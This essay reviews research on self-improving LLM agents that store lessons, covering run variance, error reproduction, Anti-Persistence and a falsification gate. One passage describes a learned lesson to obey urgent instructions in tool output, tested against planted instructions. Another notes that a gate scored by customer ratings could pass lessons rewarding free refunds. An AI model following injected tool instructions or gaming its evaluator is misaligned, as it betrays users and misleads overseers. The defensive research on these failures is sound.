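An agent that learns as it works can end up with different lessons each time, because its early successes and failures determine what it writes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much this matters for Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They didn't test ExpeL or ACE, but the agents they tested also build up lessons over hundreds of tasks. They used GPT-5 mini, repeated each experiment three times, and told the model that wrote the lessons whether each run had actually succeeded.

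On the 180 WebArena tasks that involve GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but these differences are large enough that a small gain from a single run is hard to trust.

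The order of the tasks mattered more. On all of WebArena, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks without memory. With ReasoningBank and the usual order, the success rate was 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with tasks that involve images, the order had less effect on ReasoningBank but still hurt Agent Workflow Memory.

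They point out that WebArena's usual task order runs roughly from easy to hard. Without memory, the agent solves about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after task 150. Its first lessons therefore come mostly from successes. Real users bring tasks in any order, so an agent working for them won't have this advantage. The gains that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank also started from weaker agents. On the same subset of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReasoningBank scored slightly below the 55.3% that GPT-5 mini reached without memory.

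Many of the stored lessons were sensible in general but useless in a browser. Some recommended using an API (a direct connection between programs), which the agent didn't have. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so the agent could be left waiting until time ran out. On map tasks, where the website didn't always load in time, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the method entered the memory. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the method later, so chance differences early in a run could have lasting effects.

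Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson writer the scoring criteria, the website's error messages and a list of things not to recommend. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory. A lack of information about the task and the website therefore explains only part of the loss.

### The case for rule lists

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) gives four reasons to improve an agent's text instead of its weights. People can read the text, changing it takes few resources, parts of it can move to another system, and it avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks destroys a model's earlier abilities. Leaving the weights alone does protect those abilities, but lessons stored as text can also be lost, as Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse to 122 tokens shows.

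On FiNER, ACE spent $2.90 on tokens, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, mainly because ACE didn't keep rewriting the whole memory. However, its long list makes each later task more expensive to process. On AppWorld, the list more than doubled the input text, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which made up 92% of the input in one test.

Rules can also transfer to tasks where past runs would be of little use as examples. Zhao and colleagues took ExpeL's rules from HotpotQA and applied them to FEVER, in which an agent checks claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4 first adapted the rules using a few FEVER examples, and success rose from 63% with plain ReAct to 70%. Without these examples, the rate was only 65%. Rules may therefore need some adjustment to a new setting, as one would expect if they had lost some of their conditions.

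ACE has some of the best results across different fields. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised average performance on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.5%, and accuracy on a set of medical diagnosis questions from 75.2% to 90.2%. It also tolerated a fair number of harmful lessons. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a model deliberately write harmful lessons at every fifth step on FiNER, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. It fell below that of the model without memory (70.7%) only when harmful lessons were written at every step.

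Because the rules are plain text, a person can also delete a bad one, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues did with the WebShop procedure. A mistake in a model's weights is much harder to remove. But someone has to notice the bad rule first, and a rule such as "wash objects before you put them in place" looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know which tasks the agent will face.

Gains can also be consistent between runs. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model improved an agent's memory using a few failed training tasks. With its original memory, the agent solved 54% of 86 held-out tasks. Every separate attempt to improve the memory produced a gain too large to be explained by chance, and the best added 17 points. The researchers tested each memory after learning had ended, so the order of the test tasks couldn't add bad rules to any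 it already contained. Ye and colleagues' agents kept writing new lessons throughout the test.

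## Error reproduction: how a false rule shapes the runs that later rules are drawn from

An agent that keeps writing lessons bases each new one on runs in which it was already following old ones. If an old lesson is false, those runs may contain the mistake it caused, and the agent may record that mistake as a new lesson. Deleting the old lesson may then not help, because the new one repeats the mistake. How likely this is depends partly on how closely agents follow the lessons they retrieve.

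### Similar tasks, similar outputs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured error reproduction in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one predicts the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies types of attack from network traffic. Their memories hold past tasks and the agent's output for each, not written lessons. For each new task, the program retrieves one to four similar past tasks, which the agent reads as examples.

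Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved ones and how similar their outputs were. For the hospital agent, they converted the questions into vectors to compare their meaning and used a plagiarism detector to compare the programs. With all three agents, more similar tasks had more similar outputs, a pattern they call experience-following.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied their examples. Similar questions often have similar right answers, so two programs can match even if the agent ignores the example. The researchers also plotted running averages while the memory was filling up, and two averages that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

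The experiments that changed the examples give better evidence. When researchers kept the driving agent's retrieved tasks but replaced its own paths with correct ones, it did better immediately. In another test, they added random errors to the paths in its initial memory, and its performance dropped within 500 tasks. The agent stored nothing new in that test, so the bad examples alone caused the drop.

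If the agent also stores its output, an error it has copied becomes an example for later tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. The driving agent fell further behind its error-free version over the run when the program stored every path, or every path that a language model approved, but gradually caught up when the program stored only paths close to the correct one.

### Choosing what to store and what to delete

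The table shows each agent's success rate under four storage rules.

| What the program stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, since a working agent doesn't have the correct answers.

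Approval by a language model lets some failures through, as any self-graded memory does. It still helped the hospital agent a great deal, even though the only check was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. But it didn't help the driving agent enough to beat a fixed memory of correct examples.

Xiong and colleagues then had the program delete an entry once the agent had used it several times and the average result on those tasks fell below a threshold. When results were scored against correct answers, the deletions raised the hospital agent's success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model scored the results instead, the network agent's rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model's scoring errors led the program to delete good examples.

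Deleting entries that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy when the stored runs had passed the strict check.

Some of the deleted entries looked correct but made poor examples. The new task resembled the old one, but the agent's output didn't resemble the stored output. In the ACL version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that even seemingly correct runs can mislead an agent, and that the results of later tasks provide "free quality labels" for old memories. These labels require no extra work only if there is already a reliable check on the later tasks.

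### How a mistake can outlive the rule that caused it

Deleting a false rule doesn't undo the runs it guided. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, a preprint from October 2026, Wang and colleagues describe how the error could return through those runs. The program stores a run that the rule guided, and a model later uses that run to write a new rule with the same error. They call this error reproduction, to distinguish it from the simpler case in which the agent keeps retrieving the original rule.

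The invented washing rule, "Wash objects in the sink before you put them in place", can illustrate the loop over two rounds.

1. In the first round, the agent has to put a plate on a countertop. It reads the rule, washes the plate and puts it down. The task didn't ask for a clean plate, but the sink is nearby and the agent finishes in time. It does the same with a cup that belongs in a cabinet. The program stores both runs as successes.
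2. A reviewer notices the washing rule and deletes it. The two runs stay in memory.
3. In the second round, a model reads the two runs to find out why they succeeded. In both, the agent took the object, washed it and put it in place. The model writes, "To place an object, take it, rinse it at the sink, then put it down."
4. The next task is to put a pencil on a desk in a bedroom. The agent reads the new rule, looks for a sink until it runs out of actions, and fails.

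The success labels in this example are correct, and the new rule is a fair summary of what the agent did. But the memory contains no run in which the agent skipped the washing and still succeeded. Mistakes that usually do little harm probably survive this loop more often, because a mistake that made the first runs fail would give the model evidence against it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its old ones. Hiding the old lessons wouldn't break this loop, since the model learns about the washing from the runs. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, who say that agents can get stuck on mistaken conclusions they saved earlier and then reread. If Wang and colleagues are right, deleting those conclusions may not be enough to free the agent from them.

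They also split the loop into three probabilities. Suppose an audit has flagged some rules as probably harmful. Then:

chance of storing a flagged rule in this way = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that a model writing a new rule reads at least one run that had a flagged rule in its context. If it does, α is the chance that the new rule is also flagged, and η is the chance that the program then stores it. With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the product qαη is 0.16, so about one new rule in six would be flagged and stored after the model read such a run.

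This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it isn't evidence that the loop occurs or that errors grow over time, but it does suggest three ways to intervene. A program could lower q by leaving out runs made under flagged rules, α by improving how the model writes rules, or η by rejecting more of the bad ones. Deleting the original rule keeps it out of future runs but doesn't change the runs already in memory.

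### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. Before each task, the program retrieves similar past runs and uses them in one of four ways:

- **None:** the agent reads the runs as they are.
- **Imitation:** a model describes useful patterns of action from successful runs.
- **Strategic:** a model writes a plan based on successful runs.
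- **Corrective:** a model writes warnings based on failed runs, with one success for contrast if there is one.

After the task, the program stores the run and discards whatever the model wrote. It also logs which option it used and whether the agent succeeded, and this log helps it choose an option for the next task:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past tasks compared, normally ten, and n is how many of them used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if a model had to write guidance. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The second term favours options that few of these tasks used, so one failure is less likely to rule out an option permanently. This gives some protection against the hot stove effect, at least for the choice among the four options.

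In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Two of ten similar tasks used corrective guidance, with an average reward of 0.65, so corrective guidance scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four. The model reads three failed runs. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched cabinets and drawers for the microwave. The model writes a warning about each mistake, and the agent completes the task in six steps. The program then discards the warnings.

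Stored runs still reflect the advice that shaped them, even after the program discards it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the washing example, the runs with the plate and the cup would remain in memory, and a model could recommend rinsing again. But that advice would last for only one task, and the model would write it with that task in view, so it might notice that nobody asked for a clean pencil. The disadvantage is that the program also discards good advice, which the model then has to work out again.

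### The comparison over ten rounds

Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with memories that stored only runs, only rules, or both. They also tested plain ReAct, Reflexion, ExpeL and AutoRefine, which regularly deletes its least useful rules. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game based on primary-school science.

In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The program then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The researchers repeated this three times with each of three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The table gives success rates after the tenth round for four of the nine model-benchmark combinations, and the last column gives the average over all nine.

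| Method | Llama, ALFWorld | Llama, ScienceWorld | Gemma, ALFWorld | Gemma, ScienceWorld | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 29.3% | 9.4% | 72.7% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 5.0% | 96.7% | 51.3% | 45.0% |
| AutoRefine | 36.3% | 15.3% | 88.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Reflexion | 46.7% | 22.8% | 98.0% | 44.5% | 52.9% |
| Rules only | 42.7% | 18.9% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
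| Runs and rules | 33.3% | 7.2% | 95.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Runs only | 41.6% | 20.0% | 96.0% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 54.7% | 30.6% | 97.3% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did best in seven of the nine combinations. Reflexion beat it on ALFWorld with Gemma by about one task in 134. Storing both runs and rules beat it on ScienceWorld with Gemma by 2.2 points, but Anti-Persistence's scores there varied so much between repeats that the gap could easily be chance.

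Stored rules helped or hurt depending on the model. ExpeL's rules raised ALFWorld success by 24 points with Gemma and 18 with Qwen, but with Llama they lowered it from 29.3% to 7.2%. Wang and colleagues don't explain this drop. Llama was the weakest of the three models on these tasks, so it may have been less able to recognise when a rule didn't apply.

Adding rules to stored runs lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. With Llama, the agent that stored both got worse in the later rounds, particularly on ScienceWorld. By the tenth round, it averaged only 1.15 calls to the model per ScienceWorld task, compared with 5.25 for the agent that stored only runs, so it must have ended most tasks almost as soon as they began. This suggests that the decline came from early termination rather than a buildup of errors, although a buildup would produce a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues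 also suspect early termination but haven't established the cause. A rule might have led the agent to stop early, or the software might have failed.

AutoRefine's results suggest that deleting rules isn't always enough, though Wang and colleagues note that their version also differed from the other memories in how it retrieved and wrote rules. AutoRefine scored a rule mainly by how often tasks succeeded when the rule was in the context, so a false but harmless rule could score well. The washing rule, for example, would have received credit for both the plate and the cup.

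The new design scored higher than storing only runs in all nine combinations, by an average of 6.4 points. It also used slightly fewer calls per task, about 9.3 against 9.5, but the number of calls doesn't reflect how much text each one contained.

Further tests with Qwen make the lead look less secure. Wang and colleagues varied how quickly old feedback lost weight, how many runs the program retrieved and how many past tasks it compared. Their default settings beat all eight alternatives on both ALFWorld and WebShop. Every alternative still scored higher than storing only runs on ALFWorld, but none did on WebShop, where the alternatives had success rates between 44.7% and 50.0%, compared with 50.7% for storing only runs and 54.0% for the default settings. This makes the WebShop result more doubtful. If the researchers chose their defaults after seeing results like these, the main scores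 on both benchmarks are somewhat optimistic.

### The effect of keeping the guidance

Anti-Persistence differs from the other memories in several ways, including how it chooses among its four options. To isolate the effect of discarding guidance, Wang and colleagues also ran a version that kept the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
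| Llama, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is the best evidence for their design, because the versions differed mainly in what happened to the guidance after each task. The effect was again largest with Llama.

The stored guidance did not necessarily reproduce errors. A model had written each piece for one task, so even accurate advice could mislead an agent on another. The warning against looking for the microwave in cabinets is good advice when the opening description lists a microwave. It doesn't help on a task with a fridge, and it takes up space that could have held another past run.

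Checking the rules first didn't solve the problem. In a separate WebShop test with Qwen, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before the program stored it. This raised the success rate of the rules-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The added rules stayed fixed during this test, so they can't have harmed the agent by producing new false rules. The researchers report no measure of uncertainty for these results.

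### Whether old errors cause new ones

Wang and colleagues looked for this loop by tracing each new rule to its "parents", the stored rules that were in context during the runs it was drawn from. They flagged a rule if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on held-out tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

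This association could arise in several ways without any inherited error. If an agent retrieves a harmless rule mainly for hard tasks, the audit may flag it because those tasks often fail. New rules drawn from the same type of task will probably be flagged for the same reason. A parent and its descendant may also appear together in some of the same failed tasks, so their flags aren't independent. And a rule with many parents is more likely to have at least one that the audit flagged.

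The flags may also be unreliable, because a rule can be flagged after only three retrievals. Suppose an agent succeeds on 43% of its tasks and retrieves a harmless rule in three of them. The audit flags the rule if at most one of the three succeeds, which would happen by chance about 60% of the time. This much noise could hide a real link between parent rules and their descendants, or suggest one that doesn't exist.

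Wang and colleagues call the audit descriptive and acknowledge that they haven't rechecked its totals against the detailed logs. They also don't report how many rules were in each group. The audit therefore gives a reason to investigate error reproduction, but no estimate of how often it happens.

A more controlled test measured the immediate effect of a false rule. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each rule for AppWorld. Qwen solved 23% of 30 tasks without any rules, 40% of the same tasks with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. With the incorrect rules, it solved about one task fewer than with no rules, a difference that could easily be chance. With the correct rules, it solved about five more.

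The researchers didn't have a model write new rules from these runs. Doing so would test the loop directly. They could delete both sets of supplied rules, have the same model write new ones from each group of runs, and count how often the original mistakes came back. If a mistake came back more often after runs with the incorrect rules, that would be evidence that those rules caused the difference, because the tasks and the model would be the same for both groups.

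## The falsification gate: testing a lesson before it is stored

In the AppWorld comparison, the researchers measured a rule's effect by having the agent attempt the same tasks with and without it. A program can do this for every new lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe such a test, called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), in the preprint *When Should Agents Remember?*. FGSE tests what the agent does after reading a lesson, while other remedies, such as using a program to extract failures, changing the writing instruction or having two reviewers approve each lesson, try to improve or check the text. The test seems a good way to catch over-general lessons, but it needs a reliable evaluator, and several of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile.

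### Gains nearby and harm at the boundary

Before building the gate, Tang and colleagues studied an agent that summarised each run as a free-form lesson and stored it untested. They measured each lesson's effect on several groups of tasks:

effect on a group = average of (score with the lesson − score without it)

An evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 1. The formula gives three measures:

- Near-transfer gain is the effect on tasks that call for the same behaviour in a different setting.
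- Boundary harm is any drop in score on tasks that look similar but fall just outside the lesson's proper scope.
- Archive harm is any drop on tasks the agent has already mastered.

The rule "Wash objects in the sink before you put them in place" can score well on one measure and badly on the others. The numbers here are invented.

| Tasks | Solved without the rule | Solved with the rule | Result |
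|---|---|---|---|
| Put a clean object somewhere | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Gain of 0.50 |
| Put an object somewhere, clean or not | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 | Boundary harm of 0.31 |
| Heating and cooling tasks already mastered | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Archive harm of 0.13 |

A developer who replayed only the original run, in which the agent forgot to wash the mug, would see the failure become a success and keep the rule.

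In the study, many lessons helped on similar tasks but caused harm at the boundary. The researchers scored each lesson from 0 to 1 for specificity, giving higher scores to lessons that stated explicit conditions and exceptions. Broad lessons caused substantially more boundary and archive harm than specific ones. When the researchers rewrote useful but harmful lessons with a narrower condition, many kept their benefit and caused less harm.

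Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept only those that had improved the episode they came from. This is a little surprising, since one would expect even a weak filter to help. Perhaps the lessons that change the outcome of their own episode also change behaviour the most elsewhere.

Lessons that helped on similar tasks but did harm elsewhere were common in a later run of the full method. The program stored 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected 101 others that had also improved similar tasks by the required amount, and that a program looking only at gains would have stored. Those 101 lessons failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to expose them and lowered scores on mastered tasks by 4.9 points, compared with 1.3% and 0.6 points for the stored ones. The program selected lessons by these same measures, so the differences don't show that it predicted later harm.

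### How the gate works

1. After an episode, a model proposes up to three lessons. Each has a condition, a behaviour, an expected effect and an evaluator that can check it.
2. The program collects eight similar tasks, 16 counter-cases (tasks chosen to expose an over-general lesson) and 16 tasks the agent has already solved.
3. It applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it.
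4. It stores the lesson if the average gain on similar tasks is at least 0.03, the lesson fails on no more than 5% of the counter-cases, and the average loss on solved tasks is at most 0.01.
5. If the lesson helps but does harm elsewhere, and a narrower condition would separate the good cases from the bad, the program narrows the condition once and repeats the test.
6. Otherwise, it rejects the lesson.

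The counter-cases come from the archive of solved tasks, altered versions of the original task, and new tasks written by a model. The program gives priority to tasks near the boundary of the lesson's condition, tasks that resemble the lesson's setting but don't meet the condition, and solved tasks that look similar. With a limit of eight tests, this search found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random selection.

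In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentions "reschedule". The lesson raised scores on similar tasks by 10.4 points but failed on three of 16 counter-cases, because some of these requests required a second event, a cancellation or a changed reminder. The program then limited the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event. The narrower lesson raised scores by 7.6 points and passed every counter-case.

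Another candidate lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It improved performance on several similar tasks but failed on five of 16 counter-cases, some of which contained planted instructions. The program rejected the lesson because no narrower condition cleanly separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

The search has a weakness, however, because it relies on the condition written in the lesson. The washing rule's condition covers every task in which the agent puts an object in place, so the paper's formulas would count putting a mug on a desk as a similar task, not as one outside the condition. Suppose four of the eight similar tasks require a clean object. If the rule adds three successes among those four and causes two failures among the other four, the net gain is still one task in eight, or 0.125,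 well above the threshold. The program would then probably need a solved task of the same kind in its archive to catch the mistake.

The definition of a failed counter-case is also too broad. A lesson fails if the score drops or if its expected effect doesn't occur. For a lesson about return flights, the expected effect is a booking with two legs, so the definition would count a correctly booked one-way flight as a failure. The program presumably checks the expected effect only where the lesson applies, but the formula doesn't include that restriction.

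### What 16 counter-cases can establish

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass every counter-case to stay within the 5% limit. A lesson that does harm in 10% of such cases still has a 19% chance of passing all 16 (0.9 to the power 16). A developer would need 59 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

The program can also reject a good lesson by chance. If the agent has a 5% chance of failing each counter-case for unrelated reasons, the program will reject a harmless lesson 56% of the time. Luck can also help a lesson pass, because a single lucky success on the similar tasks is enough to exceed the required gain. Tang and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds, and the median stored lesson had an effect in the same direction in more than 90% of the repeats. This makes it less likely that most of the gains were luck.

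The strict limit also conflicts with the results for the 380 candidates. If every stored lesson had passed all 16 counter-cases, the lessons' average failure rate would be zero, not 1.3%. That run must have used more counter-cases or counted failures differently.

The paper's mathematical guarantee applies to a stricter gate, not to the simpler thresholds used in the experiments. The stricter gate allows for the uncertainty of small samples. With only eight similar tasks, at 95% confidence, that allowance is larger than the highest possible gain, so no lesson could pass. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that even the stricter gate covers only the kinds of task that the program tests.

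### Results against ungated memory

With DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.4% for ACE, which adds lessons without testing them this way. On retail customer-service tasks, the rates were 72.4% and 66.5%. About 3.6% of the lessons FGSE stored harmed performance on held-out tasks, compared with 7.9% for ACE. With GPT-4o, FGSE had a much smaller lead on WebArena over another method that reuses past experience on websites, solving 39.2% of tasks compared with 36.7%.

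These methods differ in more than the gate. A better comparison is between FGSE and versions of it with one part removed or replaced.

| Version | WebArena | AppWorld | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No counter-cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No test on solved tasks | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| Language model as evaluator | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
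| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |

The counter-cases cut the share of harmful lessons by about two-thirds but raised task success by only two or three points. The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the version without them did. The main text says it lacked only the counter-cases, but the appendix says it stored every lesson that improved its source episode.

Free-form lessons lowered success the most, which fits the earlier finding that broad lessons do more harm. But the structured format requires an expected effect and an evaluator as well as a written condition, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. The result with a language model as evaluator fits the evidence from self-graded memories.

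How often lessons do harm also seems to depend on the task. A separate breakdown lists rates from 1.9% on school mathematics to 13.1% on a test of memory for long conversations. Only four of its 14 figures are below 3.6%, so if the breakdown describes the gated agent, it is hard to reconcile with the main result.

### The cost and the lessons that would still pass

The default settings use 40 test tasks per lesson. Running each task with and without the lesson takes 80 runs, so three candidates from one episode could take 240, although reusing earlier results can save some of them. Tang and colleagues report that their best configurations typically used 20 to 40 evaluator calls per candidate, which suggests either smaller tests or a lot of reuse.

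The reported totals don't show how much computation the gate requires, because they include experiments on other methods. Together, the experiments used about 841,000 evaluator calls and 555,000 model calls. A web agent usually needs several model calls to finish one task, so one would expect more model calls than evaluator calls, but several checks may have scored the same run. The gate saves some work later because the agent has fewer lessons to search. In one test, an agent with the gate reached about 70% success with 120 to 150 stored lessons, while an agent that stored everything eventually got worse as its memory grew.

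The gate can catch false facts as well as over-general rules. For instance, it can catch "the coffee machine does not accept mugs" if a test task requires the machine. It can also reject self-flattering lessons that don't improve the agent's work. But it would pass a lesson with a false explanation if the advice worked. For example, a reflection with the right location of a lamp but the wrong reason for the failure could pass if the test tasks were in the same room.

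The gate would also pass lessons that teach bad behaviour if the evaluator rewards it. If customer ratings were the score, a lesson to offer refunds freely might pass every test. Many deployed agents have no evaluator more reliable than customer ratings, and some have no safe copy of their environment. An agent can't repeat a real payment 80 times to test a lesson about payments.

### Citing the evidence

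Du's survey includes a requirement that an agent cite specific episodes for each lesson. This takes much less work because it needs no test runs, only the original records and a person or program to check them. Anyone who followed the citation for the claim about the coffee machine would see that the mug went in. A lesson with no episode behind it would also be easy to spot.

Citations would do little to keep the washing rule out of memory. The agent could cite a plate, a cup and a knife that it did wash before succeeding, and it doesn't have to look for runs that count against the rule. A lesson that names a false cause can also pass, since the cited run may not show why the agent failed. If a judge wrongly marked a run as a success, the reviewer will rely on that false label unless they recheck the run.

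Generative agents already cite their evidence in this way. Du does not report how many false lessons the requirement prevents, and considers other safeguards underdeveloped, such as confidence scores and checks for contradictions.

The agent also has to keep its original records. Du describes a hypothetical agent that has 50 interactions a day and repeatedly summarises its history. After a week, the summary may have lost a rare instruction never to call the production database directly. A citation to the summary would then point to a record that lacks the instruction. Du recommends keeping full records outside the context and noting the source of each entry, so that a user's statement can take priority over the agent's own inference.

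### Ranking lessons by later usefulness

A program can also store lessons untested and track how well the agent does when it reads them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *RetroAgent*, a method that also trains the model's weights. Each lesson starts with a utility of 0.5. After an attempt in which the agent read the lesson, the program updates its utility:

new utility = (1 − β) × old utility + β × success score

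If β were 0.2, for example, three failures would lower a lesson's utility from 0.5 to 0.26, and three successes would raise it to 0.74. The program chooses lessons by combining their utility, their similarity to the task, and a bonus for lessons it has rarely retrieved.

The bonus was important. The table gives WebShop success rates, averaged over three runs, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with each retrieval method.

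| How the program chose lessons | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 74.7% |
| Similarity | 70.1% |
| Similarity and utility | 69.5% |
| Similarity, utility and bonus | 78.6% |

Ranking lessons by usefulness didn't help until the program also gave neglected lessons a bonus. Without the bonus, results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.7 points). Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test similarity and the bonus together without the utility scores, so it's unclear how much those scores contributed.

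This method can catch harm that nobody thought to test for, because every later task serves as a test. But like AutoRefine's scoring, it can favour a false but harmless lesson that happens to be in the context when the agent succeeds. RetroAgent's training data could be used to correct for this, since half the attempts at each task use lessons and half don't. Comparing the two halves would come closer to measuring the lessons' effect, as FGSE does, but RetroAgent's utility score uses only the attempts with lessons.

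A highly ranked lesson can also contain false claims. GPT-4o judged that 15.1% of lessons from single successful runs contained invented claims, compared with 8.8% of those from single failed runs. When the model writing the lessons compared each run with one that had the opposite outcome, the rates fell to 11.9% and 3.8%. GPT-4o may have missed errors that it shared with that model.

Ranking works only if each later task can be scored reliably and similar tasks come up often enough for the agent to retrieve the same lesson repeatedly. An agent that faces a certain problem twice a year would get little evidence about its lesson for that problem, and a harmful lesson can do damage while the evidence accumulates. When RetroAgent was tested without any lessons, its success rate fell only from 78.9% to 76.8% in one version and from 82.3% to 77.1% in another, so its weights had absorbed much of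 what it learned. The weights could presumably absorb a false lesson too, in which case lowering the lesson's rank may come too late.

FGSE includes a simpler later check. It tracks how often a stored lesson fails to have its expected effect or leads to a low score, and stops retrieving the lesson if this happens too often. Without this monitoring, violations rose from 3.1% to 10.6% of the times the agent used a stored lesson, even though every lesson had passed the gate.
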